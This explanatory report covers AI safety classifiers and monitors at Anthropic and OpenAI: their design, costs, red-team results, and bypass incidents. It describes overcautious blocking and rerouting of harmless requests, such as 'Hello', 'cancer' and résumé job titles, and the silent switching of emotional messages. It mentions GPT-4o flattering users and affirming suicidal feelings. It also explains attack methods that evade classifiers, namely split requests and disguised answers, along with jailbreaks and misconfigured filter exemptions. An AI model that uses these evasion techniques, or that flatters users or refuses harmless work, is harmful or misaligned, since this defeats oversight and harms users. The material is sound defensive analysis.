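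One participant in the prototype test had also seemed to succeed. The team then found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answer but, because of a fault, the surrounding software had kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens.

### Harmless parts and harmless-looking answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that further testing showed the pair of classifiers often missed. In one, the user splits a forbidden request into parts that look harmless and places them in a longer text. The input classifier doesn't flag the text, and the request becomes recognisable only when the answering model puts the parts together. In the other, the model words its answer so that it looks harmless without the question. An attacker can combine the two to get past both classifiers.

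Both are interpretation gaps, not coverage gaps. Between them, the classifiers checked all the input and output, but the answering model responded to a meaning in the text that they did not detect, for a different reason in each case.

When a request is split into parts, the input classifier has all the information it needs but doesn't put the parts together as the answering model does. A more capable or better-trained classifier might therefore catch more of these requests. Anthropic had already trained the input classifier to block messages that try to set up a coded or disguised answer, but it can block only the attempts it recognises.

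When an answer is disguised, the output classifier may lack the information it needs to catch it. Suppose the train company's bot replies "Coach C, seat 14". That is the right answer if a passenger asked about her own seat, but a leak if she asked about a stranger's. A classifier that reads only the reply has to give it the same score in both cases, so neither more training nor a different threshold can separate them. Some disguises are recognisable without the question, and a better output classifier could catch those.

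These attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. It normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This gives some protection, since a person who needs a chatbot's help with chemistry is unlikely to notice its mistakes. But some disguises seem to reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

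### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic's redesign, published in January 2026, first replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*. It starts by checking the user's message alone. Once the model begins to answer, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the message and everything the model has written so far. The system reuses its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

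Checking the question and answer together lets the classifier use the question to interpret a disguised answer. It also helps with split requests, because the model often reassembles the parts as it starts to answer, and the result tends to resemble the coded messages the classifier was trained to block.

The combined classifier took little extra work to build, because the team found that its existing input classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, could judge whole exchanges without any special training. But the earlier pair of classifiers had used a smaller model to read the answers, so having the Haiku model read them raised the cost of running the safeguards by 50%.

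### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger model

To reduce compute, Anthropic built a cascade. A small exchange classifier checks everything, and a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks only what the small one flags. OpenAI's two-stage monitor is similar, but its first stage screens for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's screens for jailbreak attempts.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and it escalates about 10% of the traffic. If reading one exchange with the large classifier costs 1, the average cost per exchange is:

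- small classifier, on every exchange: 1 × 1/3 = 0.333
- large classifier, on one exchange in ten: 0.10 × 1 = 0.100
- total: 0.433

The small classifier therefore accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total. Running it on everything takes more than three times as much compute as running the large model on a tenth of it. Halving the number of escalations would have cut the total by only about 12%, so any large reduction had to come from the first stage.

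Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from the newer large classifier, which already needed only a third of the old one's compute because of a better model and more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. The arithmetic above gives an expected factor of 2.3, so either the published figures are heavily rounded or the second stage adds some other overhead.

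The small classifier can flag a tenth of all traffic because a flag only triggers a second check. In every 100,000 exchanges, the cascade sends about 10,000 to the large classifier and refuses about 36. As in OpenAI's design, the second stage can't catch attacks that the first one misses, so the team set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks it had collected.

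### A probe on the model's activations

The next step was to replace the small classifier with something that costs almost nothing. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which the next layer uses. A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

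Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations for the current token, taken from all the layers. The probe learns the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b in training. The first line gives a raw score, and the second turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and negative scores give lower probabilities.

The model already computes the activations to answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

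The probe also narrows the interpretation gap. A separate classifier must interpret the text itself, and it is usually less capable than the model it guards. The probe instead uses the answering model's own activations. If the model has worked out what a split request is asking for, its activations presumably contain some trace of that, however harmless the words look. Anthropic argues that these internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final answer. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so a new model needs a new probe.

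**Smoothing.** A probe that scores every token has thousands of chances to be wrong in a long answer, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. The team therefore trained the probe on the average of the last 16 raw scores:

average at token t = (z at t + z at t−1 + … + z at t−15) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 5. Alone, the one scoring 5 would give a probability of over 99%, but the average is (5 − 45)/16 = −2.5, which gives about 8%. Sixteen tokens in a row with a score of 2 give 88%. The average therefore rises with sustained harmful content but changes little with an isolated spike. The probe became less accurate with windows much longer than 16 tokens. In live use, the system uses a running average in which older scores gradually count for less, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

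**Learning from labels for whole exchanges.** Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same innocent paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, because half of the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". The team avoided this by giving each position in the text its own weight in training:

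weight at t = exp(average at t) / (sum of exp(average) over all positions)

This is the softmax formula again, applied to positions in a text rather than to intents. If the average score is −4 in the innocent opening and 3 in a later harmful passage, the later position gets exp(7), or about 1,100, times as much weight. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. A high score in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so training penalizes it heavily, which is appropriate when one flag can end an answer.

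The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all from people whose attacks weren't in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it. It did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the large one. More attacks succeeded when the team removed the smoothing or the weighting, or when the probe used fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which would inconvenience chemists and biologists if it had the final decision. Because the exchanges had already been collected, nobody could adapt an attack to the probe.

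### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A student's question about an industrial process might score 1.5 on the probe and −4 on the classifier. The final score is 0.825 − 1.8 = −0.975, a probability of 27%. If the classifier score had also been slightly suspicious, at 1, the final score would have been 1.275, or 78%.

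Averaging helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched the large classifier's less closely than the two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. So combining the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no extra computation. The team chose the best weights for each combination using the same data it tested them on, which slightly inflates all the results. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference.

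In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would therefore process about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. The probe uses almost no compute, so by the same arithmetic as before, the average compute is about 0.055 per exchange, compared with 0.433 for the cascade. The cascade therefore uses about 7.9 times as much compute, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving the paper reports.

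| System | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. That fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

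The improvement in refusals is harder to credit to the new design. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, but this compares 0.05% with 0.38 percentage points for the early 2025 system. When the team rebuilt the old pair of classifiers for the new paper, that version refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something other than exchange classifiers and probes, perhaps better training, different thresholds or a change in what people were asking. The final system refused about a third less than the rebuilt pair, but somewhat more than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the figure in the paper includes every refused query, some of which may have been harmful.

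### What the red-team counts can support

Anthropic paid people to attack each of the four systems with eight forbidden questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Because some systems faced many more attempts than others, the paper compares vulnerabilities per query.

| System | Model it guarded | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries |
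|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

All three newer systems have lower vulnerability rates than the old pair, and the last has the lowest, but these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. The old pair and the exchange classifier had 15 vulnerabilities across 921,000 queries, 226,000 of which went to the exchange classifier. If a query had been equally likely to lead to a vulnerability in either system, the exchange classifier would have had about 3.7 of the 15. It had two, and chance would produce a result that low about one time in four. The same calculation for the old pair and the final system gives an expected 3.1 of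 14 vulnerabilities for the final system. It had one, and chance would produce a result that low about 15% of the time.

The three newer systems all read question and answer together, so combining their results gives better evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If every system had the same rate of vulnerabilities per query, these three would be expected to have 12.4 of the total of 21, and chance alone would give them eight or fewer less than 5% of the time. So judging whole exchanges probably helped. But the 5% figure overstates the evidence, because it treats every query as a separate attempt, while an attacker may send thousands of similar queries to develop a single jailbreak. It also isn't possible to tell from the counts whether the probe made the system safer than the cascade before it.

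The conditions also changed between the tests. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that a system's resistance depends mainly on its classifiers. Before testing the cascade, though, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Participants received sample questions with the marking criteria, which should have made vulnerabilities easier to find. Queries no longer used up credits, so participants may have sent more of them for each idea they tried, which would lower the rate per query without making the system safer. Nobody can tell which of these changes had the largest effect.

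The time attackers needed is no better as a measure. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which according to the paper is longer than the quickest find in any of the other three systems. But the fastest of thirteen attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack. Against the old pair of classifiers, four attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

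The cascade had the same rate of vulnerabilities per query as the exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that got all eight answers out of the cascade or the final system. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A clean result from a bounty programme therefore depends on the attackers' skill and tools as well as on the system. The paper reports no comparable break of the final system, which, unlike the cascade, includes a probe.

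How easily attackers find weaknesses also depends on what they can observe. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers unprotected versions of its models, documents about the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores as they attacked. Anthropic says the scores sped up the search for vulnerabilities. An ordinary user learns only whether the system stopped an answer, but a score also shows whether a change of wording has brought an attack closer to success. This feedback is useful in a test because the company wants to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

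Outside testers have continued to find new jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the company's account that the British institute does much better at this than Anthropic's other channels.

### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

None of these tests could have revealed the largest known failure of Anthropic's biology safeguards, because in that case the classifiers weren't running. Anthropic disclosed the failure in a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

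Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms those people used. Their traffic carried a marker, intended only for internal use, that turned off blocking. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Blocking was still off on these platforms throughout December 2025, the month Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate.

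The same marker switched off the logging of flagged exchanges, so no flags reached any reviewer. If the system had kept recording flags without acting on them, someone might have noticed that contractors' conversations were continuing after being flagged. Instead, Anthropic could only find out what had happened by going back to the raw conversations.

Anthropic says that it exempts certain users from the classifiers after vetting them by hand, including checks on their organisation and its information security. Anthropic did not vet the contractors this way. Their vendors screened them, and according to the Risk Report, many of those vendors couldn't have kept out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. The report says that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired, for instance to do red teaming.

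To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for harmful biological content in everything people had written on the platforms during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from contractors whose job was to attack the models.
- 62 had neither explanation.

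Staff read all 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is reassuring, but the review may have missed some misuse. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 went through what people had typed. If it didn't also read the model's answers, Anthropic was searching for misuse with an input check, a year after learning that such checks miss requests that only become recognisable in the answer. A malicious contractor could also have hidden misuse most easily in red-teaming conversations, and staff read only about one in twelve of those that the model had marked.

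In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, Anthropic hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a second failure, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them direct access to its models. For about two weeks, they could use the key to access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic closed that route the day it learned of it from an outside tip.

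Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that faults in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, and that even a perfect classifier is useless if it is misconfigured. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other such gaps it doesn't know about. thezvi agrees, and writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

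## ChatGPT's biology monitor and safety router

OpenAI's safeguard against biological weapons also works in two stages, but the first only detects whether the topic is biology. In September 2025, ChatGPT gained a second system that starts by detecting a topic. When this system detects a sensitive or emotional topic, it goes straight to enforcement by having a different model answer the message.

### From topic to threat category

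OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the biology monitor released in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and read a user's connected files. OpenAI had no firm evidence that this model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions as if it could.

The topic classifier passes biology content to a reasoning monitor, for which OpenAI uses its Safety Reasoner. The monitor identifies which category of a threat taxonomy, if any, the response falls into, and this determines whether the user may see it.

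| Category | What it contains | Ordinary users | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | Help with almost no legitimate use | Block | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Practical help with designing, altering or spreading a self-replicating agent, even for a vaccine | Block | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | General scientific explanations | Allow | Allow |

The last column describes an access programme that OpenAI was still building at the time. The programme shows why the monitor needs more than one harmful category. If everything dangerous had the same label, the policy engine couldn't give a vaccine researcher access for her work while still refusing to help her with a weapon.

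The two stages check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI acknowledges a small gap in coverage, because forbidden information may briefly appear in the summary of the model's reasoning or in the display of the agent's steps, even if the system then blocks the answer. The company thinks this information is rarely detailed enough to be useful.

### Multiplying the two recalls

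OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold so that it would catch at least 95% of biology content, and published these results:

| Stage | What it looks for | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | Text resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual use | Deliberately difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

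Suppose ChatGPT writes 1,000 answers that it shouldn't show, and both recalls apply to them. The topic classifier passes on 960. The monitor catches 83.8% of those, or 804. The recall of the whole system is therefore:

0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or about 80%

Of the 196 answers that get through, the monitor misses 156 and the topic classifier misses the other 40. Even a perfect monitor would raise the system's recall only to 96%.

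Multiplying the two numbers gives the exact combined recall if the first is the share of harmful answers that the topic classifier flags, and the second is the share of those flagged answers that the monitor catches. OpenAI's numbers don't measure these shares. The 96% is the classifier's recall on all biology content, most of it presumably harmless. The classifier may do better than that on plainly worded dangerous requests and worse on disguised ones. If it recognised only 70% of disguised requests, the combined recall for them would be 0.70 × 0.838, or about 59%.

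The 83.8%, though, probably understates how well the monitor handles straightforward cases, because its test included jailbreaks that got past an earlier version and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The 80% therefore illustrates how the losses accumulate and is not an estimate of ChatGPT's actual recall.

If OpenAI had tested both stages separately on one set of harmful answers, multiplying their recall rates would also require their mistakes to be independent. That condition would matter little here, since the combined recall would range only from 79.8%, if the monitor would have caught all 40 answers lost at the first stage, to 83.8%, if it would have missed them all. The difference between the two test sets could matter much more.

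Even if a disguised question gets past the topic classifier, the classifier can still catch an answer that is openly about biology.

About a quarter of the texts that the topic classifier flags aren't about biology, but these mistakes only waste computing power, since the monitor can clear them. When the monitor wrongly flags a text, however, a user loses a legitimate answer. In its difficult test, 35% of the monitor's flags were wrong. OpenAI says it chose high recall knowing that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

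### What attackers and account reviews added

In August 2025, OpenAI put the same two stages around gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, the GPT-5 models that reason before they answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the earlier recall figures because OpenAI didn't test the monitors again, but it reports new results from people who attacked the system.

On a platform run by the testing company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI examined 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two weren't real violations. This is much better than 83.8%, but the participants may not have been trying to get past the monitor.

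The British government's AI Security Institute had more help, including the policy text and the monitors' written reasoning. It found one jailbreak that got past every layer, which OpenAI was still fixing when it published the card. OpenAI argues that a real attacker developing this jailbreak would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

This argument depends on account-level enforcement. OpenAI expects anyone who wants to build a biological weapon to need a model's help over weeks or months. If each harmful answer had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance of getting ten in a row would be about one in ten million. But a universal jailbreak works on many questions, so the successes wouldn't be independent. The pattern of requests from one account could still reveal the attacker.

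Automated systems and biology experts review suspicious accounts. They can ban users, look for the same person returning under another account and, in extreme cases, inform the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-team traffic from ChatGPT agent. Every active red-teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. The process can therefore catch people who ask many forbidden questions in a short time, but someone who spreads milder questions over several months would be harder to find.

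OpenAI considers it unlikely that a user could assemble dangerous knowledge this way, and cites a study in which people without a biology background took two quizzes. Those with ChatGPT agent scored about six points higher than those without it on one quiz and one point lower on the other. But each quiz lasted an hour and OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it provides little evidence about what a determined person could collect over weeks.

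When another company builds software on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may use it through one developer's account. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole service. It may hold back each answer to a user it has already flagged until the monitor has cleared that answer.

### The safety router

GPT-5 already had a router when OpenAI added a safety router for emotional conversations. The ordinary router sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. It is trained partly on which answers people prefer and when they switch models themselves. Those would be poor training signals for a safety router, because a person in distress may prefer the model that agrees with them.

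The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reports how Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the new router. When a conversation turns to "sensitive or emotional topics", the router sends the message to a stricter model. The switch applies only to that message, so the next one can go back to the model the user had chosen. OpenAI didn't notify users of the switch, and ChatGPT would tell them which model was answering only if they asked.

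OpenAI had first presented routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". It had reason to worry about vulnerable users. In spring 2025, an update had made GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model, so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 was cold. A router could let them keep GPT-4o for most messages while a more cautious model answered the risky ones.

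A user named Lex found that the router often switched harmless emotional or personal messages to a different model. It did the same with questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Messages that might be asking for something illegal seemed to go to yet another model. Critics found the silent switching patronising and said it blurred the difference between protecting children and restricting everyone.

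Whether these harmless messages count as false positives depends on the policy. Moving a message from someone who misses her grandmother is a mistake if the router is for acute distress, but correct if it is for any emotional topic, as Turley's description suggests. In the second case, the complaint is about the policy, not the detector. Outside tests can't determine which case applies, and The Decoder doesn't report how often the router moved ordinary messages.

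Every flag from the router also affects the user, because a different model answers, whereas most people who ask ChatGPT about biology never learn that a monitor read their question. If the router had the topic classifier's precision, 263 of every 1,000 messages it moved would be off its topic. Those users would still get an answer, though from a model they hadn't chosen, and that is usually a smaller loss than a refusal. This may be why OpenAI was willing to apply the router so broadly.

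Not telling users about the switch makes more sense for biology than for emotional conversations. An attacker can learn from a visible flag, but most people who write to ChatGPT about their feelings aren't attackers, and they may notice that its tone has changed without knowing why.

### Distress that builds over many turns

A man might mention over several evenings that he has lost his job, stopped seeing friends and isn't sleeping. Later he says he has found a new home for his dog, and then asks for help with a letter to his sister. Any one of these messages could come from someone who is coping well, but together they are a reason to ask how he is.

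A detector loses a lot of information by judging the five remarks separately. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in danger, and that each remark is three times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. A single remark raises the chance that the user is in danger from 0.1% to about 0.3%. All five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, giving odds of 243 to 999, or a chance of about 20%. The true figure would be lower, because troubles such as unemployment and poor sleep tend to occur together even in people who aren't in danger. But a 20% chance clearly calls for a response, while no sensible threshold would flag a message for a 0.3% chance.

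Turley's description of how the router moves messages doesn't reveal how much of the conversation its detector reads. The detector could read everything and still make a new decision at every turn. Access to the full conversation may not be enough to keep safeguards reliable. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work well in short conversations but can be less reliable in long ones, where ChatGPT may give answers it would normally withhold. The company was also working on safeguards that would carry over from one chat to the next.

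OpenAI says that, as part of its response, it trained ChatGPT's answering model to recognise possible signs of delusion or mania and to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. This helps even when no detector sends the message elsewhere, because the model that detects the signs also writes the answer.

In May 2026, OpenAI added *safety summaries*, which give the answering model relevant context from earlier in the conversation or from other conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include, and how long the model should consider it. The right duration isn't obvious, because a remark about suicide matters a great deal the next morning, but the person shouldn't have to discuss it whenever they ask for a recipe a year later.

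A summary gives the answering model much more information than the label "distress" would. Label loss can still occur, for instance if the summary includes an alarming sentence but omits that the user was quoting from his novel.

OpenAI began with suicide, self-harm and threats to other people. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the company's internal tests found that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% rise could mean going from 40% to 60% safe responses or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also chose difficult cases for the tests, and the results don't show how often the summaries make ChatGPT treat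 an untroubled user as in danger.

### Age prediction and the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT's handling of sensitive subjects also depended on an estimate of the user's age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter rules for anyone "known or predicted to be under 18". Astra isn't supposed to engage in romantic role-play with these users or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships, and it has tighter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges.

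A separate finding about age partly answers the critics of the 2025 router, because the policy engine can be strict with a teenager and leave an adult alone even if both write the same words. But the finding is still a guess. The Decoder said in 2025 that ChatGPT wasn't very accurate at working out who its users were, and that OpenAI planned to check official documents only in some regions.

Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas of OpenAI's tests for under-18s. OpenAI ran those tests with the protections for teenagers switched on, so they measure how Astra behaves once the system has the right age. In use, the system must also predict the age correctly, so the two success rates multiply, as they do in the biology monitor. OpenAI's card doesn't include an accuracy figure for the age prediction, so the following percentages are hypothetical. If the system recognised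 90% of teenagers, and Astra applied the stricter rules correctly in 95% of those teenagers' conversations, about 86% of all teenagers' conversations would get the intended treatment.

OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. It ran the tests with and without *safety context*, which combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports significant gains on every set. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also emphasises risks that emerge from the wider context. It doesn't mention the 2025 router, but it is a short summary, so the router may still be running.

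The biology monitor still has two stages and now also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. The main change is that the first stage now combines updated topic classifiers with new ones that read Astra's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does with Claude's. A flag from any of them sends the text to the second stage. If two classifiers each missed 4% of the relevant texts, and their misses were independent, 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, would escape both. The gain would be smaller if they tended to miss the same texts, and their false alarms add up.

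OpenAI first added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. In riskier uses, they can pause an answer while the user is reading it. A separate check then examines the text, and the answer either continues or ends there. After a false alarm, the user only has to wait briefly, whereas Anthropic's system from early 2025 would have cut the answer off.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra together with its safeguards. The combined system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals. It didn't separate the monitor's blocks from Astra's own refusals, so it's unclear which became stricter.

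OpenAI also considers an account's history. If an account looks risky, Astra can apply a stricter boundary that it learned in training and refuse questions it would answer for other people. In cybersecurity, the monitors also read more context for risky accounts. OpenAI can take milder steps than a ban, such as asking someone to apply for a vetted programme. Considering the account's history lets OpenAI respond to a series of requests that are each acceptable on their own, although a researcher who works on dangerous subjects every day can produce a similar series.

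All of this depends on connecting one request with the next, which isn't always possible. OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra that looks for harmful actions the user never asked for and can normally pause the conversation when it finds one. Some software built on Astra sends every request separately, without a conversation identifier. The monitor still checks those requests and can raise an alert, but it can't connect them or stop the next one.

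## Claude Fable 5 and the fallback to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers for dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude Opus model usually answers instead. Anthropic chose Opus because it can do less harm, whereas ChatGPT's safety router switches people to a stricter model.

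Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four subjects that trigger the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, *distillation* (copying a model by training another on its answers), and work that would speed up the development of the most advanced AI.

### What happens after a flag

Claude's apps rerun the blocked request on Opus in the same conversation. They show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flag pauses the conversation and lets them reword the message. Opus has its own safeguards,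 which can also block the request.

When a request is blocked, developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get a refusal by default, with a category for the reason. They can have their own software retry with another model or ask Anthropic's servers to do it, so they control part of the policy engine. A developer who sets up neither may not notice the refusals at first, because they arrive with status code 200, which normally means a request succeeded.

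The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This avoids the kind of coverage gap that Eurostar's bot had, but a user can lose access to Fable 5 because of a web page she never opened.

### Why a softer action allows a stricter threshold

An operator should act on a suspicious request when the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the loss it is likely to cause:

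p × H > (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the request is harmful, H is the harm that the action would prevent, and L is what a harmless user loses from it. Suppose a harmful request does 1,000 units of damage if the stronger model answers it and 100 if the weaker one does. Suppose also that a harmless user loses 1 unit from a refusal and 0.1 from getting the weaker model's answer.

| Action | H | L | Worth doing if p is above |
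|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Fall back | 900 | 0.1 | 1 in 9,001 |

With these invented numbers, falling back makes sense at about a ninth of the risk that would justify a refusal. The operator can therefore set a lower threshold, which catches more harmful requests along with many more harmless ones. When p is above about 0.9% in this example, refusing is better than falling back, because the weaker model still does some damage. Anthropic likewise still uses its older classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons outright.

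Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra caution a *safety margin*. The company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says it accepted more false positives so that everyone could use the model's other abilities. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly weakens the safeguards will get answers only to requests that were probably harmless.

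Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

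Anthropic says that the technique reached only into the safety margin. Opus 4.8 and other weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. Once outsiders treated a breach of the margin as serious, Anthropic had to defend it like any other boundary, so it didn't work purely as a buffer.

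### What harmless users lost

For most purposes, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, isn't much weaker than Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 scored four points higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. But the fallback mainly hurts people who want Fable 5 for one of the restricted subjects. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards performed at about the level of Opus 4.8, so security professionals gained almost nothing from the new model.

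Complaints began at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. According to the website Noqta, the researcher Mike Famulare triggered the fallback by typing "Hello", the immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that the word "cancer" triggered it too, and job seekers couldn't get help with résumés that contained titles such as "Application Security Architect".

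These cases probably have different causes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. A detector that labelled the protein question "biology" was therefore right, and the rule was too broad. The résumé cases look more like detector errors, since a job title isn't a request for help with an attack. "Hello" is harder to explain, but the classifiers also read stored memories and files, so something other than the greeting may have triggered them.

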